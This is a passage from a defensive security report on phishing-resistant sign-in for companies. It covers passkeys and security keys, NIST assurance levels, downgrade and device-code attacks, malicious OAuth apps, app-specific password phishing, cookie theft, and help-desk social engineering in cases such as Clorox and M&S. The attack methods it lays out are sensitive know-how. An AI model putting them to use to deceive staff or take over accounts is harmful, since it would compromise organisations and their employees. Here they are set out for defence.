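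With a smart card, the signature covers the opening messages of the encrypted connection, so the server rejects a signature that an attacker relays over another connection. NIST considers this slightly stronger than tying the signature to a site's name, because it works even against an impostor who has tricked a certificate authority into issuing a certificate for the genuine name. Administrators can also revoke a lost card centrally, whereas they have to remove a passkey from each account where the user registered it. A company that already has smart cards has little reason to replace them, but one without them would need much less infrastructure for security keys than for smart cards.

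| | Device-bound key | Synced passkey | Smart card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the private key is | In one device | In a cloud account and on the devices linked to it | On the card |
| What the signature is tied to | The site's name and the page's address | The same | One encrypted connection |
| What a caller might still obtain | The device and its PIN, if she posts them | Access to the cloud account, or a shared copy of the key | The card and its PIN, if she posts them |

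The last row matters most against a persuasive attacker. Posting a security key to a stranger is a strange thing to do, and it takes a day or two, during which the owner cannot use the key. Sharing a synced passkey may take a few taps. NIST's *Syncable Authenticators* notes that some services let users share keys, and even encourage it as a safer alternative to sharing passwords. Some of these services require the two devices to be close together, which would stop a remote caller, but others are less strict.

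Attackers can also target the cloud account that stores the passkeys. If it accepts a password and a texted code, a caller can relay those and may then be able to recover the passkeys. NIST recommends encrypting them with a secret that the cloud provider does not know. This protects well against a thief at the provider, but a user who believes the caller could reveal the secret too. An attacker could also use the provider's account recovery, which relies on people the company does not employ. A synced passkey therefore prevents attacks through a false sign-in page but moves some of the risk to the cloud account.

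A company can reduce that risk by allowing passkeys only in cloud accounts that it manages and by turning off sharing. This is probably a good choice for most of its 4,000 staff. People who lose a phone still have their passkeys, so they call the help desk less often, and the help desk has fewer occasions to make an exception. For the forty administrators, the convenience does not justify giving attackers another way in.

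To enforce such a distinction, the server must identify the kind of device it is registering. WebAuthn includes a flag that shows whether a key can be copied to other devices, but software that imitates a security key could set the flag falsely. Attestation is stronger evidence. It is a statement of the device's make and model, signed with a key that the manufacturer put into the device. A company that buys only one model of security key can reject all others at registration.

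However, attestation does not show who is holding the device. An attacker can buy the same model for a few tens of dollars, and its attestation will be valid. Many consumer passkeys have no attestation, so NIST advises public websites not to require it, because users might fall back on texted codes instead. A company that issues its own devices does not have this problem.

### What NIST requires

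The fourth revision of NIST's standard, which Temoshok and colleagues published in July 2025, has three levels of assurance. Level 1 accepts a password alone. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* sets these rules for the other two:

| | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Factors | Two | Two, including a cryptographic key |
| Phishing resistance | The site must offer it | The user must use it |
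| Synced passkeys | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Longest session before signing in again | 24 hours (recommended) | 12 hours (required) |
| Longest idle time | 1 hour (recommended) | 15 minutes (recommended) |

At level 2, US federal agencies must go further and require their staff, contractors and partners to use phishing-resistant sign-in. The standard is voluntary for private companies unless a contract or regulator imposes it.

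A level 2 site only has to *offer* a phishing-resistant method. The example company could give every employee a passkey, leave texted codes switched on, meet level 2 and still lose an account to the mail-migration call. A buyer who wants to know whether a supplier can withstand such a call should ask which methods it has switched off, or ask for level 3.

The revision also tightens the rules for older methods. It bans email as a second channel for sign-in, as well as voice recognition, which is sensible now that attackers can clone voices. It still allows texted codes and automated calls, but as a "restricted" method. An organisation that uses them must offer an alternative, warn its users of the risk and plan for when NIST withdraws permission. The revision no longer accepts push approvals in which the user only compares two numbers and taps "yes".

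### Results from companies that use keys

Google was the first large company to report results. It began requiring its staff to use security keys in early 2017, and in 2018 it told the journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since then. Google supplied the count itself, and there was no comparison group.

A 2019 study by Google, New York University and the University of California, San Diego compared how well sign-in methods withstood attacks on ordinary Google accounts. Texted codes stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. Phone prompts stopped 99% of bulk attacks and 90% of targeted ones, and security keys stopped all attacks of both kinds. The figures for codes and prompts are now mainly of historical interest, because they partly reflect how many attackers in 2019 set up a relay, which has since become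 easier. GuidePoint describes a console that looks up employees' phone numbers, sets up the false site and relays whatever the victim enters, so UNC6671's callers, who use it, need no technical skill.

The closest thing to a natural experiment came in the summer of 2022, when attackers texted links to false sign-in pages to staff at two technology companies, Twilio and Cloudflare. At Twilio they reached the data of about 125 customers, a number the company later raised to 209. At Cloudflare they tricked three employees but got into no systems. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes the standard, cites security keys as the "linchpin mechanism" in that defence. Cloudflare says at least 76 of its employees received the messages, so about 4% were tricked. That is well inside the range of 1% to 25% suggested earlier for one person's response to one good attempt, so Cloudflare's staff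 were apparently not much harder to fool than other people. The false page also requested a code from an app, but Cloudflare's staff signed in with security keys and had no code to enter.

The attack on Cloudflare failed in the way the standard predicts, which makes luck or good management a less likely explanation. Either could still have contributed, since two companies can differ in many ways besides their sign-in method, and Cloudflare also responded quickly.

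GuidePoint reports that UNC6671's phishing attacks in 2026 succeeded against organisations that had not enforced phishing-resistant sign-in. Most victims already used a second factor, and some had keys for part of their staff or as one option among several. This suggests that partial rollout is a common reason for failure. However, GuidePoint does not break down the 83 targets by sign-in method, so its evidence does not give a success rate with or without enforcement.

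### The weakest method still switched on

Many sign-in pages include a link such as "try another way" for people who have left their key at home. In a relay attack, the attacker's software is using the real site, so the attacker can follow that link. The false page then shows the victim a box for a texted code, and the relay works as before. This is called a downgrade attack, and the victim's security key doesn't prevent it because the key is never used.

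If an account accepts several sign-in methods, a caller's chance of success is at least his chance against the weakest one. If he has a 10% chance against a texted code and none against a key, his overall chance is still at least 10% while the account accepts both.

The same logic applies across a company. Suppose 3,800 of the 4,000 staff can use only keys, and 200 can still use texted codes. If each of the 200 has a 1% chance of complying with a call, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. The attacker does not need to know who they are, since it can call everyone. The chance falls to 5% only if no more than five such accounts remain. A rollout that is 95% complete therefore gives much less than 95% of the protection.

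For a week in July 2025, attackers seemed to have found a way past the keys themselves. Nahorney and Overstreet (2025), in *PoisonSeed bypassing FIDO keys to 'fetch' user accounts*, described an attack on a customer of their employer, the security company Expel. An employee had entered a user name and password on a false page. The attackers passed these to the real site and requested cross-device sign-in, which lets someone use a passkey on a phone to sign in on a computer. The false page then showed the real site's QR code, the employee scanned it, and, according to the post, the attackers gained access to the account.

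Expel soon changed its description from a "bypass" of the keys to a "downgrade" (SC Media, 2025). On July 25, Expel withdrew the claim altogether. Its *An important update (and apology) on our PoisonSeed blog* (2025) explains that the logs showed the site accepting the password but every later check failing, so the attackers never got in.

Cross-device sign-in defends against this by requiring the phone to be close enough to the computer that requested the QR code for a Bluetooth signal to pass between them. The employee's phone was presumably nowhere near the attackers' computer, so the request would time out.

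Biometric Update's *Hackers successfully use social engineering attacks against FIDO keys*, whose headline predates the retraction, quotes the journalist Dan Goodin, who argues that the sign-in would fail even at close range because the phone's signature would contain the address of the false site. He seems mistaken in the case of a copied QR code. The attackers' own browser writes the address into the record, and they have opened the genuine site in it, so the addresses would match. If that is right, only the Bluetooth check stops the attack. It is good enough against a caller in another city, but it would not stop an accomplice with a laptop in the company's car park, since NIST allows a wireless range of up to 240 metres. A company that worries about this can refuse sign-ins by phone and require its administrators to plug in a security key.

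Goodin also advises administrators to think hard before they let a key-protected sign-in fall back on something weaker, and that advice holds regardless of what happened at Expel's customer. Some products do not let administrators turn off the weaker methods. A spokesperson quoted in iTnews' *"PoisonSeed" attack does not bypass hardware MFA* calls on software makers to let customers switch off every phishable method. Companies would do well to check for that setting before buying an application. If the application does not let them switch off texted codes, they will have to put it behind a sign-on service that does.

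### Who gets keys first, and what to switch off

The example company should start with its 40 administrators and 12 help-desk agents, because each of them can grant other people access. Each needs two device-bound keys, 104 in all, so that anyone who loses one can still sign in without calling the help desk. The next group is anyone who can export customer records or move money. This includes customer-service staff, like the employee at Odido, who would come last in a rollout ordered by seniority. Everyone else can follow with passkeys on company-managed phones and laptops.

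Attackers can use the rollout of these keys as a pretext, as UNC6671's callers have done, so staff should know beforehand how the company will and will not contact them about it. The checks on who may register a key need as much care as the keys themselves.

For each group, the company should set a date on which its accounts stop accepting any other sign-in method. For the first 52 people, this can be the day on which both of their keys work. If the company has to remove methods one at a time, it can start with texted codes and phone calls, which an attacker can also intercept by stealing the phone number. Removing every method matters more than the order, because a caller can relay whichever one is left. Fallbacks also include recovery codes, temporary passwords, old mail programs that accept a password alone, and applications outside the single sign-on service. Mitchell reports that UNC6671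 has used employees' stolen mailboxes to reset their passwords for such applications, then deleted the confirmation messages.

Sign-in logs show who still uses a weaker method, but not who registered a phone number years ago and never uses it. An attacker can still use that method. The company therefore needs a list of every method that each account would accept, including accounts for contractors, shared mailboxes and test systems. It can check the list by taking a few accounts from each group, entering the correct password and clicking "try another way" until the choices run out.

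Some accounts will keep weaker sign-ins for a while, perhaps because a factory terminal has no port for a key. Each of these accounts should have an owner and an end date, and none should have access to anything whose loss would seriously harm the company.

The change also makes the logs more useful for detecting attacks. A correct password followed by a failed key check, as in the case at Expel's customer, is a sign that someone may have given a password to a false page. Larsen and colleagues recommend looking for a failed or abandoned check followed by the registration of a new device. An alert on either pattern could reach the security team while the caller is still phoning other people in the staff directory.

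Once no account accepts a weaker method, two rows drop off the company's list of routes: sign-in with a password and code, and the sign-in prompt on a phone. Even if a caller convinced all 4,000 employees to type their passwords into his page, he could not sign in with those passwords. The other seven rows are unchanged, including the outside app that asks to read an employee's mail. She can still approve that request on the genuine site after signing in with her key.

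## Access granted without the sign-in key

Suppose the man with the story about the mail migration calls the administrator again after the company has given her a security key. This time he sends her to the company's real mail service instead of a copy of the sign-in page. He asks her to sign in as usual and approve an app called Mail Migration Assistant. The browser checks the page's address, which is correct. She touches the key and clicks "allow", which lets his app read her mail.

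The key worked as it should, because she was signing in to the genuine site. Her next step was authorization, which a sign-in key does not control. Attackers can exploit several other ordinary features in the same way, and most of these can be turned off in settings.

### Approving an outside app

Calendars, expense tools and similar apps usually get access through OAuth, a standard that lets a user share data with an app without giving it her password. The app sends her browser to the service that holds the data, where she signs in and sees the permissions the app requests, such as reading mail or downloading files. If she agrees, the service issues the app an access token and often a longer-lived token for renewing it. The service's records show an employee connecting a tool she wanted.

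From then on the app needs neither her key nor her password. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) warns that a malicious app gets past second factors, password resets and sign-in monitoring. The app's activity can also look like a trusted tool's, because the service issued the token.

This access can last a long time. *Russian cyber-espionage group used stolen cloud data to hack into organizations* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes state-backed hackers who took over an administrator's account at an American organisation in late 2025 and stayed for several months. They kept reading mail through third-party apps and found ways back in after the organisation had changed passwords and reset sessions. After a deceptive call, a company therefore has to check for new apps as well as change the password.

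### The calls to Salesforce customers

Many companies keep their customer records in Salesforce, a cloud service. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) describes how callers posing as IT support guided employees to Salesforce's genuine set-up page for outside apps and had them enter a "connection code". The code linked the company's records to the attackers' copy of Data Loader, a Salesforce tool for moving data in bulk. Some attackers renamed their copy "My Ticket Portal" to match the pretext. According to the FBI, the attackers commonly rang call centres and claimed to be closing an automatically generated ticket.

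The FBI says the group's calls began in October 2024, while KrebsOnSecurity (2025) dates the campaign from May 2025. Google published its warning on 4 June, and in the same month a similar attack stole some of Google's own data, mostly business names and contact details. One victim cut the attackers off after they had copied about 10% of its data, but in another case the attackers extracted entire tables.

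In October 2025 the extortionists opened a website naming more than three dozen companies, including Toyota, FedEx and UPS, and demanded that Salesforce pay a ransom for all of them. KrebsOnSecurity puts the total number of stolen records at more than a billion. Salesforce refused to pay. On 10 October the group published millions of customer records from Qantas, Vietnam Airlines and four other firms, according to CyberInsider's *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters leak first wave of Salesforce victim data*.

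Security keys would have stopped part of this campaign, because the callers sometimes also asked for passwords and codes. But an employee with a security key could still have typed a connection code into a real Salesforce page.

In September 2025, Salesforce began blocking most users by default from connecting an app that nobody has installed for the whole organisation, as its *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* explains. Users with the "Approve Uninstalled Connected Apps" permission can still connect such an app, and "Use Any API Client" also lets them connect apps that an administrator has blocked. A caller can still exploit anyone who holds either permission. *Cybercrime Observations from the Frontlines* (ElAhdan, McWhirt and colleagues, 2025) recommends refusing every app by default and keeping a short list of approved ones.

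Microsoft's and Google's office services can also reserve app approval for administrators, so an attacker has to get a request past one of them. If only three administrators can approve apps, rather than all forty, the chance that an attacker fools at least one falls from 99% to 27%, at the 10% rate used earlier. The approvers also work from a written request, with no caller on the line, and can look up who made the app. An attacker may still talk an employee into submitting a request with a convincing reason, so it helps to have some rules that apply whatever the reason. For example, the company could refuse any unknown publisher's app that requires permission to read all mail.

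### Codes that sign in another machine

Salesforce's connection code was a form of device-code sign-in, which exists for televisions, meeting-room screens and command-line tools that cannot easily show a full sign-in page. The device requests a short code from the service and displays it with a web address. The user opens the address on a laptop or phone, signs in and types the code. The service then issues a token to the device that requested the code.

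In device-code sign-in, an attacker can request a code on his own machine and read it to the victim. She enters it on the genuine page, where her key works normally, and the service treats the attacker's machine as her new device. The machine can be in another country because device-code sign-in lacks the Bluetooth proximity check that protects passkeys on phones. Codes usually expire within minutes, but the caller can request another while she waits.

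Turning off device-code sign-in blocks this attack because she then has nowhere to type the code. If the example company needs the feature for meeting-room screens, it can allow it only for those accounts and only from the office network. Salesforce now blocks device-code sign-in for every app the customer has not installed, even for people who had already authorised the app. Tekunda, a consultancy, reports that Salesforce removed the option from Data Loader on 2 September 2025.

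### App-specific passwords and Keir Giles

Google, Apple and others let users create app-specific passwords for older mail programs that cannot handle a second factor. Google's version is a random string of 16 characters, and anyone who has it can connect a mail program to the account. On Google's servers, this connection looks like one from the user's own older mail program. It doesn't use the sign-in key, so there is no site check.

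On 22 May 2025, Keir Giles, a British expert on the Russian military, received an email from a "Claudie S. Weber" of the US State Department, inviting him to a consultation. *Same Sea, New Phish* (Scott-Railton, Brown and Marczak, 2025), an investigation by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, found no evidence that she exists. The email came from a Gmail address but was copied to four addresses at state.gov, one of them in Weber's name. Giles could reasonably have assumed that a real official would object if something was wrong. The attacker had probably made up the state.gov addresses, knowing that the department's mail server apparently accepts messages to nonexistent addresses.

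The correspondence ran to more than ten exchanges over several weeks. When the proposed date did not suit Giles, "Weber" applied no pressure and suggested that he register on the department's guest platform for future meetings. An official-looking PDF told him to create an app-specific password named "ms.state.gov" and send her the password. The name is only a label that the account holder sees. When he had trouble creating passwords, the attackers asked for screenshots and helped him fix the problem. They apparently wanted access to particular accounts, and when he used a different one, they nudged him to repeat the steps on those.

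Giles sent the attackers passwords for several accounts. Google later detected the attack, locked the accounts and disabled the attackers' email address. Giles found a record of a suspicious sign-in attempt on 4 June. He expects someone to doctor the stolen material and release it selectively.

Scott-Railton and colleagues suspect a language model may have helped with the emails, which were fluent but rather generic. The attack depended on patience and good replies to whatever Giles wrote, and an AI agent could plausibly supply both.

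*What's in an ASP?* (Roncone and Shields, 2025) reports that when someone creates an app-specific password, Google notifies the account, its recovery address and every signed-in device. This would alert a user if someone else were using the account, but Giles had created the passwords himself and thought he knew why. Google's Advanced Protection Program, which anyone at high risk can join, prevents an account from creating app-specific passwords. A company can also block them on its work accounts, which removes this path completely.

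### The same methods a year later

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Distinct Clusters Target Individuals of Interest to Russia*, published on 20 August 2026, provides an update on the group behind the Giles attack. Paganini (2026), in *Fake Conferences, OAuth and WhatsApp*, summarises the report's findings on that group and two others, all with suspected links to Russia. The three groups targeted researchers, diplomats and defence staff in Europe and the United States.

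The group that deceived Giles, which typically pursued fewer than five people at a time, was still phishing for app-specific passwords. By June 2026 it had also begun asking people to sign in to a legitimate service and then send it the web address or "verification code" that appeared afterwards, which it could exchange for a token. In May 2026 the second group imitated the site of GLOBSEC, a security forum. The false registration form asked guests to choose a wine for a nonexistent dinner, then gave them a Microsoft device code to enter. The third group built fake file-sharing pages that led to a Google sign-in prompt and collected the resulting tokens.

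Google blocked the sites it found, which slowed the attackers but did not stop them. The second group revised its conference page within days, and the third set up at least twelve new domains within three months of Google's disruption. Many of the accounts were personal, so employers could not monitor the accounts or apply their own security settings. The example company could at least encourage its forty administrators to use Advanced Protection on their personal accounts, since an attacker could learn a good deal about their colleagues and habits from their private mail.

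### Lending someone the computer

Help desks often ask to see a user's screen or take control of the computer, so a caller who asks for the same thing does not seem strange. If the user only shares her screen, the caller can read whatever she opens, including customer records, recovery codes and any app-specific password she creates. With remote control, he can use her browser, where she is already signed in. The sites receive clicks from her own computer and session, with no sign that someone else is making them. If a site requests the key again, she touches it because he tells her to, and the key works because the site's address is genuine.

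A rule that only company computers may connect does not help either, because the connection comes from one. The company has to block every remote-control program except the one its help desk uses, and let only signed-in help-desk agents start sessions with that one. It should also turn off remote control in its video-meeting software for calls with outsiders. An attacker might still take control, but only by persuading one of the twelve help-desk agents to start a session.

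### Programs that copy session tokens

A browser usually stores its session tokens in small files called cookies. If an attacker persuades someone to run a malicious program, the program can copy these files and send them to another machine. The site issued the token after a proper sign-in, so it does not request the key again when that machine presents it. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) states that software alone cannot reliably prevent such copying on any operating system.

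The program often looks useful. In late May 2026, the group behind the false GLOBSEC page offered American academics and diplomats a "Summit Companion App" for reading a document in support of Ukraine. Paganini reports that the app installed commercial software that steals passwords and cookies on Windows and Mac computers. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (August 2026)* (2026) describes a fake Zoom installer that gives attackers remote access to a Mac and also installs the real Zoom, so that the user has less reason to be suspicious.

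The most direct defence is to let company computers run only approved programs and browser extensions. Even if the caller convinces an employee to run a program, the computer will block it unless the caller also gets it past whoever approves software.

### Tying a session to one computer

Device-bound session credentials make a copied session cookie much less useful. After the user signs in, the browser creates a key pair in the computer's security chip and sends the public key to the site, which issues a cookie that expires quickly. To get the next cookie, the browser has to prove it still has the private key, which cannot leave the chip. If each cookie lasts ten minutes, a thief who copies one at a random moment can use it on another machine for five minutes on average but cannot renew it.

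By the test used here, binding a session to a device narrows the path to access but does not close it. Malware that stays on the victim's computer cannot copy the private key, but it can act through her browser or keep sending out new cookies as they arrive. *Device Bound Session Credentials*, the World Wide Web Consortium's draft standard, lists temporary access among the things it does not prevent. It aims to leave malware "forced to act locally", where security software has a better chance of detecting it.

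It also doesn't stop a relay attack, in which the attacker's own browser signs in, because the site would bind the session to the attacker's computer. It doesn't cover the separate tokens that outside apps receive either. Single sign-on leaves another gap, because each application starts its own session after the central sign-in. Ackerman and colleagues plan to extend the protocol so that those sessions depend on the same key.

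Deployment is still at an early stage in 2026. Chrome gained the feature on Windows in the spring. Ackerman and colleagues give the version as 146, but Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* gives 145, so 146 is the safer minimum. Ackerman and colleagues promised a Mac version in a later release. On 28 May, Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced that the protection was on by default for Google accounts in Chrome on Windows. Google reports a "significant reduction in session theft" on protected sessions but gives no figure.

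Few other sites offer Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC). Report URI, a web-security service, has offered them at every login since 1 September, and Helme (2026), in *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, believes it was among the first outside Google to do so. Microsoft's web framework had only experimental support that month (Lock, 2026, *Experimental support for Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) in ASP.NET Core*). The hosting company Vercel began its rollout in November (Zorz, 2026, *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews*).

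A site can also turn on device-bound sessions without getting their protection. In *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials*, Helme found two faults that turned bound sessions back into ordinary ones while everything seemed to work. A company can test for this by copying a cookie to a second computer, waiting for the cookie to expire and checking that the second computer cannot renew it.

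For most applications, the company will have to rely on checking the computer instead. ElAhdan and colleagues recommend admitting only machines that have a company certificate, an approved operating system and working security software. This also gives some protection against device codes, because the attacker's machine has no certificate. But a thief with a copied token never signs in, so a check made only at sign-in will miss him. Salesforce has an option to check the network address on every request, which blocks a stolen token used from outside the company's network.

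### The work each setting interrupts

Each of these settings blocks something people do for good reasons. If staff have no other way to do it, they will request exceptions, and an attacker can request those too. Before changing a setting, the company should check its logs to see who uses the feature. Salesforce advises administrators to review the list of connected apps, install the ones they trust and block the rest.

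| Route | Setting | Legitimate work it interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an outside app | Only a few named administrators can approve apps | Trying out a new calendar, survey or reporting tool without waiting |
| Entering a device code | No device-code sign-in, except for listed accounts | Signing in on shared screens and in command-line tools |
| Creating an app-specific password | No app-specific passwords | Old mail programs, and office scanners that email documents |
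| Sharing a screen or remote control | Only the help desk's tool, and no control by outsiders in meetings | Remote repairs by software suppliers |
| Running a program that copies tokens | Only approved programs and browser extensions | Developers' experiments and urgent installations |
| Using a copied token on another machine | Managed devices only, with checks throughout the session, and bound tokens where the site offers them | Work on personal phones, borrowed computers and contractors' own laptops |

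## Issuing, replacing and recovering keys

A sign-in key protects an account only if the company is careful about which keys it registers to it. If an attacker with a story about a mail migration can register his own key to an administrator's account, he no longer needs hers. He can sign in on the genuine site, and the server will accept his signature until someone notices the extra key.

Okta, which sells sign-in software to companies, reports that until 2025 most of the social engineering it saw targeted passwords and one-time codes. Since then, it has seen a growing number of attacks in which the attacker starts an enrolment or a password reset and tricks the user into approving it. Okta says attackers changed tactics because phishing-resistant sign-in works. In one recent month, a fifth of the warnings it sent to customers were about fake web addresses containing the word "passkey".

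### From first issue to removal

A company makes decisions about a key at several points, and a different person can be persuaded at each.

| Point | Who can be persuaded | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| First issue | Whoever adds new starters or changes a delivery address | A key to a real or invented employee's account |
| Adding a key | The employee | A second key on her account |
| Reporting a loss | The agent who takes the report | Her real key stops working, which makes her easier to deceive |
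| Replacement | A help-desk agent, or a manager who vouches for the caller | A working key |
| Removal | Whoever closes leavers' accounts or cleans up after an attack | A key that should have gone keeps working |

It should be easy to report a lost key but hard to get a replacement. Temoshok and colleagues tell organisations to treat a lost key as stolen and suspend it promptly. One factor, such as a password, is enough to make the report, because leaving a stolen key active usually does more harm than suspending a good one by mistake. An attacker who makes a false report can then phone the employee and offer to fix the key that has just stopped working. But the report itself gives him no access, as long as the agent who takes it cannot also issue a new key.

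Removing an attacker's keys and devices is easy to forget because people think a password change ends an attack. KBY Technologies' *Device Code Phishing* reports that the security company Huntress found 468 Windows devices that attackers had used device codes to register at 305 organisations in November 2026. The devices kept working after the victims changed their passwords. NIST requires a dated record of every key and device on an account, and recommends noting where each registration came from. Whoever cleans up can use that record to remove everything added after the attacker's call, so they don't have to ask the employee which keys are hers and risk her mistaking the attacker's key for her own.

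### False passkey enrolment

In April 2026, a group that Okta tracks as O-UNC-066 began targeting companies that use Microsoft 365. It publishes stolen data under the name Pink, one of the names Google has linked to UNC6671's methods. Bordjiba (2026), in *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment*, reconstructs the attack from the code of the group's false site. (Entra is Microsoft's sign-in service for organisations.)

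1. A caller tells the employee that she has to register a new passkey and sends her to a page with her company's logo and background.
2. She enters her user name and password. Someone on the attackers' side probably types them into Microsoft's real page to see which second factor it requests.
3. The attackers show her the matching false page. She types a code or enters a number in her phone app, and they are signed in as her.
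4. The false page then gives her something to do. It shows her a list of random words, tells her to save them as a "recovery key" and tests her on the last one. Meanwhile the attackers register their own passkey to her account.
5. The page tells her that her passkey is ready.

Microsoft's real passkey registration process doesn't include a list of words, although cryptocurrency wallets use one. An employee who has never registered a passkey has no reason to find the list odd.

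Microsoft also emails the account owner whenever someone adds a passkey, to alert her to fraud. In this case the genuine email arrives just after she thinks she has registered a passkey, so it confirms the caller's story. The attackers can even give the passkey a name she will recognise, perhaps using words from her list. Like Google's notices about app-specific passwords, the email gives almost no protection to someone who believes she made the change herself.

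The notice is more useful if the company also sends a copy to people who were not on the call. If its security team has a list of the keys it has issued and when staff should receive them, an enrolment that matches nothing on the list is suspicious, even if the employee believes it is legitimate.

Part of this account is inference. Bordjiba writes that Okta had not directly observed the compromise of Microsoft accounts, and that the likely purpose of the screens in step 4 is for the attackers to enrol a passkey. Okta's later summary states this purpose as fact.

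Microsoft's *passkey themed social engineering leads identity cloud compromise* (9 September 2026) supports most of the story but not that detail. Microsoft, which had been tracking such intrusions since May, found that the passkey was often only a pretext for a relay attack or a device code, and that the attackers then added a phone number, an authenticator app or a program that generates codes. In a log from 4 September, they added a code generator just under three minutes after the employee's own phone app had last authenticated her. In another case, they had apparently registered an app days before they came back to use it. A company should therefore look for new sign-in methods after a suspicious call, even if it finds nothing wrong that day.

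An employee who takes the call on her personal phone may also open the fake page on it, outside the company's monitoring. Microsoft says her memory of the call is sometimes the only evidence of how the attack began. In a smaller number of cases, the attackers used an account they had already taken over to send messages about passkeys to colleagues on Teams, where they appeared under the account owner's real name.

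The pretext has also become more believable. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would begin making passkeys the default in Entra from 1 September. As the change reaches each organisation, people who use texted codes or phone calls see a real prompt to register a passkey at their next two-factor sign-in. This is a good change, but for some months many employees will expect the request that the callers make.

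If the example company accepts only keys at sign-in, this attack fails at step 3 because the employee has no code to type. False enrolment therefore mainly endangers companies that have not finished switching to key-only sign-in.

### A password reset during the call

The second group Okta describes, O-UNC-067, attacks the password reset instead of the sign-in. It has been active since at least June 2026 and targets organisations that let employees reset their own passwords. According to Okta, the group first tests whether a stranger can reach the reset link and which checks follow. If any of those checks is a code or a phone prompt, the attackers call an employee and start the reset while she is on the line. She receives a genuine code or prompt, and the caller persuades her to read out the code or tap "approve".

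Okta has not seen this group use a false site. Checking page addresses therefore doesn't help employees detect the attack, and a security key has no false address to reject. The reset page also offers the attackers a list of ways to prove their identity, so they can pick the weakest.

A new password should not be enough to open an account that requires a key. However, some companies let anyone who passes the same weak checks used for a password reset enrol a new sign-in method, so an attacker can add the one he lacks. This is the same downgrade attack, made through the recovery page instead of the sign-in page. A company that has switched off texted codes for sign-in should check that they are also off for recovery, since the two settings are often separate.

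### Persuading the help desk

An attacker can also bypass the employee and ask the help desk to reset her account. CyberScoop's *The phone call is the new phishing email* explains that such calls are included in the 11% of intrusions that Mandiant attributes to voice phishing. Jurgen Kutscher, a vice president at Mandiant, told CyberScoop that the calls take time and skill, so attackers make them when they expect a large return. If AI could make the calls cheaply, they would be worthwhile for smaller returns too.

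The best-known case, the September 2023 attack on MGM Resorts, is poorly documented. It disrupted the company's hotels and casinos, and MGM put the cost at about $100 million. vx-underground, a group that collects malware, posted at the time that the attackers found an employee on LinkedIn and then needed only a ten-minute call to the help desk. This account seems to have come from the attackers' side, so the ten-minute figure may be a boast.

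The attack on Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, happened a month earlier. Much more detail about it is public, though most comes from one side of a lawsuit. Clorox is suing Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, for $380 million. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes a transcript from the complaint in which the caller says he has no password and so cannot connect. The agent replies, "Oh, OK. OK. So let me provide the password to you ..."

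In Clorox's version, as reported by The Record, the caller wanted a new password for an employee's Okta account. When the agent asked him to connect to the company network first, he said he had no password for that either, and the agent reset both passwords. He then said his Microsoft second factor was not working, and the agent reset that too. Clorox alleges that nobody ever checked who he was, and that he called again the same day.

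Cognizant denies responsibility. It says Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it "reasonably performed", and Cyber Daily quotes it as calling Clorox's security "inept". *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the case continue. The ruling does not settle what happened on the calls. SecurityWeek says nobody has confirmed the attack's supposed link to Scattered Spider, a group known for this method.

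The procedure Clorox says the agents ignored is at least as worrying to a designer as their alleged failure to follow it. If the usual verification tool was unavailable, the agent was supposed to ask for the employee's user name and manager's name. An attacker can often find a manager's name on LinkedIn and guess a user name from an email address, so an agent who followed the procedure could still have reset the account for the wrong person.

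The British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) lost its online shop for weeks after an attack in April 2025. In the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), M&S chairman Archie Norman says the attackers got in on 17 April through "sophisticated impersonation" and that M&S noticed two days later. He says they "didn't just rock up" and ask for a password change, but posed as a particular person, with that person's details. He estimates the lost profit at £300 million before insurance and other recoveries.

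Norman told MPs that a third party was also involved in the entry, but did not name it in that account. Many people assumed it was the M&S help desk, which the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) ran. According to Alliance News, TCS investigated whether the attackers had got in through its help desk and said it found no fault. M&S has since given the help-desk contract to another supplier. TCS told Retail Systems (*M&S ends TCS helpdesk contract*) that the bidding began in January 2025, before the attack, and was unrelated to it. The change of supplier is therefore weak evidence about how the attackers got in.

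### What NIST requires for recovery

NIST uses "account recovery" only for people who have lost the means to sign in at the level they need. If someone forgets a password but still has a key, setting a new password counts as adding an authenticator, and she can use the key to prove who she is. The standard recognises four main methods of recovery.

| Method | NIST's limits | Who could give it away |
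|---|---|---|
| A saved code that the user keeps offline | At least 64 random bits, usable once | The user |
| A code sent to an address or phone on file | At least six digits. Valid for 10 minutes by text or call, 24 hours by email and 21 days by post within the contiguous US | The user, or the mobile operator |
| A code sent to a trusted contact | Up to 24 hours longer | The contact |
| Repeating the original identity check | As strict as the first check | Whoever carries out the check |

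To recover a level 2 account, the user needs two recovery codes obtained by different methods, one code plus an existing factor, or a repeat of the identity check. A password seems to count as an existing factor. If so, a password and a texted recovery code are enough to recover the account, and a relay attacker collects both. The example company could require a key for every sign-in, follow these rules exactly and still lose an account to an attacker over the phone.

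Level 3 has the same recovery rules, except for accounts whose owners went through the strictest identity check, in person, when they enrolled. To recover such an account, the owner has to match a biometric sample, such as a fingerprint or facial image, that staff took at that visit.

The rules for adding a key are stricter, but they also leave a gap. The user has to sign in first, normally at the level the new key will have. But at level 2, she can use a password and a texted code if the account still accepts them. Temoshok and colleagues also allow a "binding code", which lets someone who has signed in on one device register a key on another. The code works once and for no more than ten minutes, but an attacker on the phone needs far less time. The standard warns that an attacker could trick a user into supplying one.

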